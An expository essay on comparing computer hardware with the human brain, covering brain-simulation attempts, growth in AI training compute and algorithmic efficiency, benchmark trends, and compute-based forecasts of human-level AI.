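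Developers then made a lot of progress on learning without labels, although they had no theory of it. They give a neural network part of a text, have it predict the next word, and adjust its weights according to the error. The right answer is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This idea already existed in 2016. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that suits graphics chips because it processes all the words of a passage at once during training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design as the company's model of the year before but over 100 times as many weights. It could translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write short programs, although nobody had programmed it to do any of these things.

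Shortly before GPT-3 came out, Carlsmith gave some examples of what a human brain can do, including solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature*, and getting a perfect score in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. Language models now routinely write complex software and are very good at Putnam problems.

Training uses computing power and data to produce, in Carlsmith's words, "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". A developer with more computing power and data can often get better software without knowing why it is better, so Zuckerberg was wrong to think that understanding had to come first.

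But he was right about what was missing. Learning without labels turned out to be as important as he said, and faster chips running 2016 methods that relied on labelled data would probably not have produced GPT-3. His remark that we don't understand how general learning works is also still largely true. Carlsmith points out that neural networks are hard to interpret even though researchers can inspect and change every part of them.

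### Running a model and producing one

The brain comparisons of Moravec, Kurzweil and Urban concern the speed needed to run a program. Training is separate and usually takes much more computation, because it involves running the model a huge number of times and adjusting it along the way. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as many. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could classify a picture in ten microseconds but would take almost three hours to train the model.

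Developers train a model once, but it runs every time someone uses it. ResNet-152 would have to classify a billion pictures to use as much computation as its training did. A larger model takes more computation both to train and to run.

A computer as fast as the brain that learned as efficiently as a child would take about 20 years to reach an adult's abilities. To finish in three months, a developer would need 80 such computers and a way to divide the learning among them. If the training method needed 1,000 times as much experience as a child does, the developer would need 80,000 computers. The date when a computer as fast as the brain costs $1,000 is therefore a poor guide to when anyone can afford to train a model that does what a brain does. After training, though, the same 80,000 computers could run 80,000 copies of the model.

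### Memory and communication

Processors sit idle when data doesn't arrive in time. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has all the memory and communication it needs, and he warns that these are often the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-equation neuron model, ran short of memory in a large brain simulation. Storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

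As computing speed has become cheaper, the imbalance between speed and memory has grown. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need four to seven chips. Those chips would have to exchange signals constantly, which takes time. For mammal brains, they identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks.

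At one byte per synapse, the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or the memory of about 350 to 3,500 Blackwell Ultra chips, though by Carlsmith's estimate a single chip has roughly the speed of a brain. AI Impacts' low price for matching the brain's memory was for hard disks, which are far too slow to supply data to a processor that needs every weight many times a second. The brain avoids this problem because its synapses both store and process information. A program that works differently from a brain might need much less memory, but no one can tell that from its speed in FLOP/s.

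### Data and experience

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, and DeepMind trained a larger version on 29 million. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play 4.9 million. Computing power could replace experience in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. Computers can't simulate a hospital or a negotiation nearly as well, so the data for most of what people do has to come from other sources.

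Language models learned from text that people had already written. They train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million by adolescence. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently children learn, because they also see, touch and move, and their brains start with structure that evolved. Still, a computer with the brain's speed and today's learning methods would need far more text than any person reads, and it could learn only from what people had recorded.

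### Energy

Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts in 2015, over a million times the brain's 20 watts. Chips have become far more efficient since then. An H100, which roughly matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed when using 16-bit arithmetic, draws up to 700 watts, about 35 times as much as the brain. That is a problem for a robot that carries its own battery, but in a data centre the electricity costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

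Matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^16 operations per second, would take ten H100s and 7 kilowatts, but matching Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, which a training cluster of 10,000 H100s uses in half an hour. This comparison leaves out evolution's much longer search for the brain's design.

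### One percent of a brain on the K computer

In 2013 a Japanese and German team led by Markus Diesmann simulated the largest network of neurons anyone had attempted, using the K computer at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1 percent of the brain's network, according to RIKEN's announcement, *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors and used about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of memory.

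Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so the simulation ran 2,400 times too slowly and covered a hundredth of the brain:

2,400 × 100 = 240,000

Hertling's factor of a million was about four times too high for this run, because he put the best simulations at a ten-thousandth of normal speed. If computing power doubles every two years, the correction shortens the wait from 40 years to 36. The 1 percent is also uncertain. It is right if the brain has a thousand trillion synapses, but if the brain has only a hundred trillion, the network had 10 percent of them and the shortfall was 24,000-fold.

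The K computer could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, which made it as fast as a brain by Kurzweil's estimate, yet it fell far short of simulating one. In 40 minutes it could have performed more than two million operations for every synapse in the simulated network, while Carlsmith allows at most 100 per synapse for each second of brain activity. Most of the machine's capacity must have been idle or used for something other than the arithmetic Carlsmith counts, such as moving signals between processors.

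The simulation couldn't have behaved like a brain at any speed, because the team wanted to test its software and the machine and had connected the neurons at random. Diesmann expected the next generation of supercomputers, about a hundred times as powerful as K, to be able to simulate the whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses. His group is now preparing a simulation on one of them, the German machine JUPITER. The news site Futurism reports that the group has shown that a spiking network can be scaled up on JUPITER to 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex and nearly 12 times as many as in the 2013 simulation.

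A computer as fast as the brain would still need a wiring diagram to simulate a real human brain, and nobody has one. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In a new project at Stanford, scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful.

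### A mapped worm and a mapped fly

The worm *C. elegans* has been hard to simulate even though researchers have its wiring map and any home computer is fast enough. Stephen Larson, who has long led the OpenWorm simulation project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what each connection does. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the rest, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often took different routes from those expected from the map. This is partly because the neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, an effect no simulation yet includes. The wiring also varies between worms of the same age, which can differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

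OpenWorm, which began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls, but signals in it run only from the nervous system to the body, with no feedback from the senses. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added this feedback. It simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, after its makers tuned the connections to match recordings from living worms. Other researchers have trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity directly. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict about 20 time steps, or some 15 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms, so the predictions are limited by data rather than computer speed.

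An experiment on a simulated fruit fly separates the effect of wiring from that of computing power more cleanly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons. They kept every setting from an earlier model and did not train the network. They placed it in a simulated body and let it search for 32 sources of odour behind walls. Then they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the same number of connections, and the same mix of excitation and inhibition, but connected to different neurons. The shuffled network needs about as much computing power as the original.

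| Simulated fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95 percent |
| Shuffled wiring | 18 percent |
| Measured wiring, without the mushroom body | 11 percent |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7 percent |

The right commands are of little use without feedback from a body. In a separate run, the researchers recorded the leg commands of successful flies and played them back from a slightly rotated starting position, with the senses disconnected. These flies reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent for flies that started from the same position with working senses.

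The wiring explains less of this behaviour than the table suggests, because the researchers wrote the rule that turns the fly towards an odour. The brain mainly supplies a single number for how attractive the odour is. In a smaller arena, fixing that number by hand restored most of the shuffled fly's success. The unshuffled model also had faults. Its escape neuron failed to drive the jumping muscle because the map omits electrical synapses. About 68 percent of the mushroom body's main cells responded to any odour, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse.

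Training can hide such gaps. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an additional neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The researchers argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the added network.

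They were criticizing the company Eon Systems, which drew wide publicity in March 2026 by announcing that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its virtual fly walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company chose the links between brain and body by hand, that controllers trained to imitate real flies produce its walking, and that learning is largely missing. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

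The sphinx shows that realistic behaviour does not prove a brain has been copied faithfully, which is a problem for anyone trying to copy one. The result is encouraging for anyone who only wants the behaviour, because training made up for having entirely the wrong brain. Real wiring may still reduce the amount of training needed. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller built on the fly's own wiring. They found that it learned to move a simulated fly from fewer examples than the networks they compared it with.

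### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Missing data can't explain every failure to understand a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the 6502 chip because engineers already know how it works. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced all the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation ran three video games, which served as the chip's "behaviours", and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of activity data per second.

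In one experiment the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study what animals or patients can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needs and another doesn't, but a careless observer might conclude that some of them exist specifically to run *Donkey Kong*.

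Complete data didn't lead to an understanding of the chip, but it did lead to a working copy, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. Researchers might also be able to copy a brain without understanding it if they could find out what each neuron does with its inputs, which they can't yet do. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed inferring function from structure among the unsolved problems of brain emulation, and recommended experiments that stimulate neurons and measure the effects.

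Removing parts can still be informative when researchers know what to look for. Minnick and colleagues found that, in a small arena, their fly reached no odour sources after they removed its mushroom body, but still reached most of them after they removed the same number of neurons at random. They knew which part to remove from decades of experiments on real flies.

### What too little hardware rules out

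A working method can be useless without enough computing power. Researchers in 1995 already knew how to train a neural network by backpropagation, but they couldn't have trained ResNet-152. The table divides the 10^19 FLOP needed to train it by Urban's figures for the computing power $1,000 bought, counting one calculation as one FLOP and assuming the hardware always runs at full speed.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Training time on $1,000 of hardware | Training time on $1 million of hardware |
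|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10^7 | 32,000 years | 32 years |
| 2005 | 10^10 | 32 years | 12 days |
| 2015 | 10^13 | 12 days | 17 minutes |

A researcher who thought of ResNet-152 in 1995 could not have found out that it worked. Even in 2005, testing one version would have taken 12 days on a million dollars' worth of computers, and researchers usually need to try many versions before one succeeds. This supports Hertling's view that decades of disappointing AI were weak evidence about what faster machines would do.

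The times in the table apply to one network and one way of training it. Researchers have since found ways to train image classifiers with less computation, so a computer that is too slow for one method may be fast enough for a later one.

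## Did AI progress keep pace with Moore's law?

Moore's law could at best describe one input to AI, the chips. Developers also decide how many chips to use, how long to run them, which methods to try and what data to train on. The resulting abilities have to be measured separately. The inputs have grown faster than Moore's law since about 2010. Abilities have also improved quickly, but they have no single rate of improvement to compare with a doubling every two years.

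### Training compute before and after 2010

For most of AI's history, the computing power used to train AI systems grew at about the pace of Moore's law. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months until about 2010, and every 4 to 9 months after that, with a best estimate of just under six months. Over six years, doubling every 24 months produces 8-fold growth, while doubling every six months produces about 4,000-fold growth.

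One would expect the early trend if research budgets stayed roughly level while computers got cheaper. The trend is based on only 19 systems in 58 years, so the match with Moore's law is loose. The date of the change is also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump, and their results hardly change if the fast period starts in 2012 instead of 2010. With either date, training compute began to outpace Moore's law about three to five years before the 2015 commentary.

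The change became widely known in May 2018 through OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The company found that the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That added up to an increase of more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given only sevenfold. (OpenAI first used an 18-month doubling for Moore's law, which gives 12-fold, as an extract on the AI Impacts website shows.)

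A doubling time of 3.4 months proved too short to describe the field. OpenAI's comparison ran from AlexNet, which won the image recognition contest in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, which was unusual because it spent most of its training compute on simulating games of Go. After AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs almost stopped growing for a while. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero.

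Epoch AI later repeated its 2022 analysis with three times as many models and concluded that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, doubling every five or six months. Growth among the ten largest models slowed to about fourfold a year around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small for the computers available, so researchers could scale them up quickly, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

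Epoch AI also checked its growth rate by extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 to the largest models of 2023. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with compute doubling every two years.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Predicted at fourfold a year | Predicted by Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 8 × 10^23 |
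| Gemini Ultra (Google, December 2023) | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 | 10^24 |

The faster trend was accurate to within a factor of two. A projection from Moore's law would have been too low by a factor of 25 for GPT-4 and nearly 50 for Gemini Ultra.

### More chips and longer training

Epoch AI has also divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the speed of the chips that developers used rose 1.41-fold, the number of chips 1.69-fold, and the length of training 1.53-fold. A rise of 1.41-fold a year is a doubling every two years, so AI chips did get faster at the rate of Moore's law. But faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth, while using more chips accounted for about two-fifths and longer training for about a third. These shares compare the logarithms of the three rates, because the rates multiply.

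Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long the largest training runs could keep growing so quickly. The computing power that a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so the increase came mainly from higher spending, and Carey expected even the richest companies to stop keeping pace within a few years. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saw the same data as a discouraging sign about AI itself, because if the advances of those years had taken 300,000 times as much computation, then each doubling had produced less progress than people thought.

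Carey was right that the pace of 2012 to 2018 could not continue, but budgets have grown much more than most people in 2018 would have guessed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These sums cover both training models and running them for customers.

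Training time will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that runs for the largest language models will reach that length around 2027. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish sooner. If training time stops growing, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

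### Methods that need less computation

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same performance from less computation. Kosko thought it had contributed nothing fundamental to AI, while Grace estimated in 2013 that it had contributed between half as much as hardware and just as much. Grace studied chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical search problem, and warned that the estimates were probably optimistic because people tend to measure progress where it is fast and easy to measure. For chess and Go, Grace attributed to software whatever improvement hardware couldn't explain.

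Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how quickly image recognition became more efficient. They retrained well-known networks and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of pictures. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as much computation for each pass. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, for a larger gain than the 11-fold improvement Moore's law would have given over the seven years between the two networks.

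The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. On the other hand, tests like this don't measure the progress that first makes something possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation. Comparing AlphaGo only with its successors leaves out that improvement.

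Other tasks improved at very different rates. In machine translation, the computation needed to reach a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years. Outside AI, software for solving mixed-integer programs, a class of planning problems, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware, although the person who measured this ran a company that sells such software.

To see how the three sources of growth combine, take the largest training runs of 2012 and 2018. OpenAI's figures give a 300,000-fold increase in training compute, of which Moore's law accounts for 7-fold. Larger budgets, and better ways to divide the work among many chips, account for the remaining 43,000-fold. By 2018, methods had become 25 times more efficient by the AlexNet measure, so:

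7 × 43,000 × 25 ≈ 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown call this product the growth in *effective compute*. A developer using the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the computation of that year's largest run to match the largest runs of 2018. At a doubling every two years, that increase would take 46 years.

### Estimates for recent models

Image classifiers are a small part of AI today, and most tests of language models become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

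score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C and D that fit all the scores best, and models that never took the same test end up on one scale.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

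C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates of k came from three families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same methods, and they averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

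That estimate is very uncertain. Two of the model families give four- or fivefold a year, the third gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates, from just under threefold to fourfold a year. For one of them, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of running freely available models fell and removed the part due to cheaper hardware.

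The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. By the formula, faster chips on their own, at 1.41-fold a year, add only 0.06 units, about a tenth of the total. If training compute as a whole grows 4.17-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, it adds 0.168 × ln 4.17, or 0.24 units. Better methods add 0.30, so compute and methods together explain nearly all of the increase.

| Source of growth in effective compute | 2012–2018, total | Share | Recent years, per year | Share |
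|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 7-fold | 12% | 1.41-fold | 11% |
| More chips and longer training | 43,000-fold | 67% | 3-fold | 34% |
| Algorithmic progress | 25-fold | 20% | 6-fold | 56% |
| All three | 7.5 million-fold | | 25-fold | |

The recent column combines data from somewhat different years, and its last two shares could easily be wrong. If methods improved only threefold a year, for example, their share would drop to 43 percent. But even if methods hadn't improved at all, faster chips would account for only about a quarter.

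Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Part of his evidence, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), is that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4, the largest models would have passed 10^27 FLOP by early 2026, so leading models can now be trained with far less compute than that trend predicts.

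Anthropic may not be typical, though. Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. He added that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade had come from making them larger. That share has probably changed since then.

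Dividing the credit like this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but the savings from some methods vary with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at around 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The researchers extrapolate to a factor of 91 at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. The transformer would have been a much smaller advance without the extra computation, so part of the progress attributed to algorithms in the table depended on chips and money.

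### The falling price of a test score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

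Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this fall in price. The price of reaching a given test score halves about six times as often as the price of computing. If chips became 1.5 times cheaper each year, roughly Epoch AI's figure, then everything else combined made a given score almost nine times cheaper each year.

The 13-fold figure is an average of very different rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Just after a model first reached a given score, prices fell 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so some of the fall may come from shrinking profits or companies selling at a loss rather than from better technology. An earlier study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics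 problems and 3.2-fold on another.

### Why abilities have no doubling time

Unlike prices and operations, ability has no natural unit, so the measured speed of AI progress depends on the test. AI took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, the photographs that AlexNet classified, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Hernandez and Brown give these figures to show that tests were becoming obsolete faster, but part of the difference must come from how hard each test was for the AI of its day.

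Even on one test the rate changes. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the scores of successive OpenAI models:

| Model | Year | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% |

Scores on this test rose by about 14 points a year up to GPT-4 in 2023 and by 2 points a year after it. Gains shrank largely because the models were nearing the highest score the test allows. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. The slowdown is much milder when measured by the distance to 93 percent, which halved about once a year before GPT-4 and once every 19 months after it.

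On broader measures, progress sped up during those same years. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The likely reason is that developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. This produced *reasoning models*, which work through many steps before they answer. The evidence for a speed-up isn't conclusive, though. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

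A third kind of measure gives a different answer. Developers track a language model's *pretraining loss*, which is how far off its predictions of text are before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for this loss in November 2026, in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss fell slowly from 2022 to early 2026 and then began to fall about seven times faster, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the research group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Measures of what the models can do show no speed-up of that size.

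The two measures can also give different results for individual models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

Whether AI abilities have kept up with Moore's law depends on the scale used to measure them, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the best models improve by the same amount each year, so progress is linear. But they also found that each step on that scale multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete, so progress measured by task length is exponential.

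### How Kosko, Marcus and Markoff fared

Kosko's view that AI's real advance lay in faster computers fits the years before 2010. It was already out of date in 2015, because training compute had been growing several times faster than better chips could account for. Kosko was right that computation mattered a great deal but overlooked the role of spending.

The claim that algorithms had contributed nothing fundamental depends on what counts as fundamental. GoogLeNet, published by Google researchers in 2014, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 4.3 times less computation, while two years of Moore's law would have given a factor of two. Hernandez and Brown attribute the later gains mostly to changes in network design, such as leaving out unnecessary connections and adding shortcuts that let signals skip layers. Developers still train all of these networks with backpropagation, the old algorithm that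 Kosko had in mind, but other algorithmic improvements contributed more than improvements in chips did.

Marcus asked how many doublings in processor power would be enough. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 21 doublings more than training ResNet-152 took in 2015. Chip speed doubled only about four times in those years. GPT-4 could write programs and discuss almost any subject, so Marcus's comparison of phone assistants with ELIZA no longer described the best AI. GPT-4 relied mostly on general methods that work for many tasks, whereas Marcus had expected more from built-in assumptions.

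Marcus's claim of "scarcely more than linear progress" cannot be checked without a scale, and on at least one reasonable scale progress is still linear. His doubts about AI's flexibility have held up better. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

In hindsight, the weakest argument was Markoff's claim that the slowdown in chips made thinking machines less likely to arrive soon. Ordinary processors did improve more slowly, but AI advanced faster over the following decade than it had before. The chips used for AI kept doubling in speed every two years, and most of the growth in effective compute came from sources other than faster chips.

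If AI chips had stopped getting faster in 2015, AI progress would have slowed, but less than Markoff supposed. Each chip in 2023 would have been about 16 times slower than it actually was. But developers were increasing training compute about threefold a year just by adding chips and training for longer, so they would have reached GPT-4's training compute about two and a half years late. The delay might have been longer, because slower chips would also have meant fewer experiments and probably slower algorithmic progress.

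## How much should the comparison count in a forecast?

Hardware parity might make some dates for human-level AI more likely than others, even though it doesn't fix the date. Grace argued this in 2015, in the same post as the price calculation. The brain may use simple methods that researchers will reproduce soon after they can afford the hardware. Or it may depend on big algorithmic secrets, in which case no realistic amount of hardware would be enough without them. Most possibilities lie between these extremes. Since nobody knows how much hardware matters, Grace concluded that parity is a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to arrive.

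Passing parity uneventfully would also be informative. It would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and weaken the view that it is fairly important. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to the view that hardware is nearly everything, in which case AI has a 90 percent chance of arriving in the decade after parity. Otherwise the chance is 10 percent in any decade. The chance for the decade after parity is then:

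0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If that decade passes without human-level AI, the chance that hardware is nearly all that matters falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent, and the chance of human-level AI in the next decade drops to 12 percent. People should therefore expect AI sooner if they learn that parity is near, but later if they learn that hardware reached it long ago.

The argument is most useful when the date of parity is known, but that date is uncertain. Estimates for parity at $100 an hour range from 2009 to about 2070. Using Kurzweil's estimate and projecting Epoch AI's recent chip prices and growth rate backwards gives a date of about 2018. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came in the years that followed. Grace's argument would lead us to expect this sort of timing, but it is only one case, and the boom also depended on budgets that grew much faster than chips improved.

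### Twelve orders of magnitude

A forecaster who knows very little about how much computing power human-level AI needs might treat every order of magnitude from 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s as equally likely. That is close to the range of published brain estimates. Suppose that budgets stay the same, computing gets ten times cheaper every eight years, and AI arrives as soon as someone can afford enough. Hardware then takes 96 years to cross the twelve orders of magnitude. Each decade covers 10/8, or 1.25, of them, so its share of the probability is:

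1.25 / 12 = 0.104

The comparison barely narrows the date, because a person who had never heard of it and guessed "some time in the next hundred years" would also give each decade about 10 percent.

In general, the probability per decade is 10 / (D × W), where D is the number of years for a tenfold gain and W is the number of orders of magnitude in the range. With twelve orders of magnitude, the result depends on the growth rate as follows:

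| Growth in affordable computing | Years for a tenfold gain | Probability per decade |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 8 | 10% |
| Epoch AI's recent chip prices | 5.8 | 14% |
| Grace's price trend from 2015 | 4 | 21% |
| Fourfold a year, like recent training compute | 1.7 | 50% |

The last row shows why a period of fast-growing budgets is a likely time for AI to arrive, whatever the brain's speed. In one decade, developers cover a range of computing power that would take half a century to cover through falling prices alone. But that rate can't last once budgets stop growing.

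The brain estimates can sharpen the forecast a little if some deserve more trust than others. Suppose the forecaster moves 30 percent of the probability to Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and leaves the other 70 percent spread evenly. With prices falling tenfold every eight years, hardware takes 32 years to cross that range, and each decade of the crossing gets about 17 percent of the probability instead of 10. Grace's peak therefore appears in the forecast, but it is low and spread over those 32 years.

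### From the brain's speed to training compute

A forecast based on the brain's speed leaves out training, which takes much more computation than running the AI. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to include it. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra expected to raise the world's economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and then estimated when someone could afford it.

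Cotra's main calculation starts from a brain speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure that draws on Carlsmith's work. She assumed that a machine would need ten times as much, 10^16, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than the brain's. She then estimated the size of the network. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per weight each time they run, and she thought a network would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with a person. People read about four words a second, for example, and take about a quarter of a second to react. From these figures she settled on roughly 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

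Larger networks need more training data, so the size determines how much experience the model needs:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per second of experience, P is the number of weights, and K and α are constants estimated from existing networks, with α about 0.8. K × P^α is the number of pieces of experience the model has to learn from, and H is the length of each piece in seconds.

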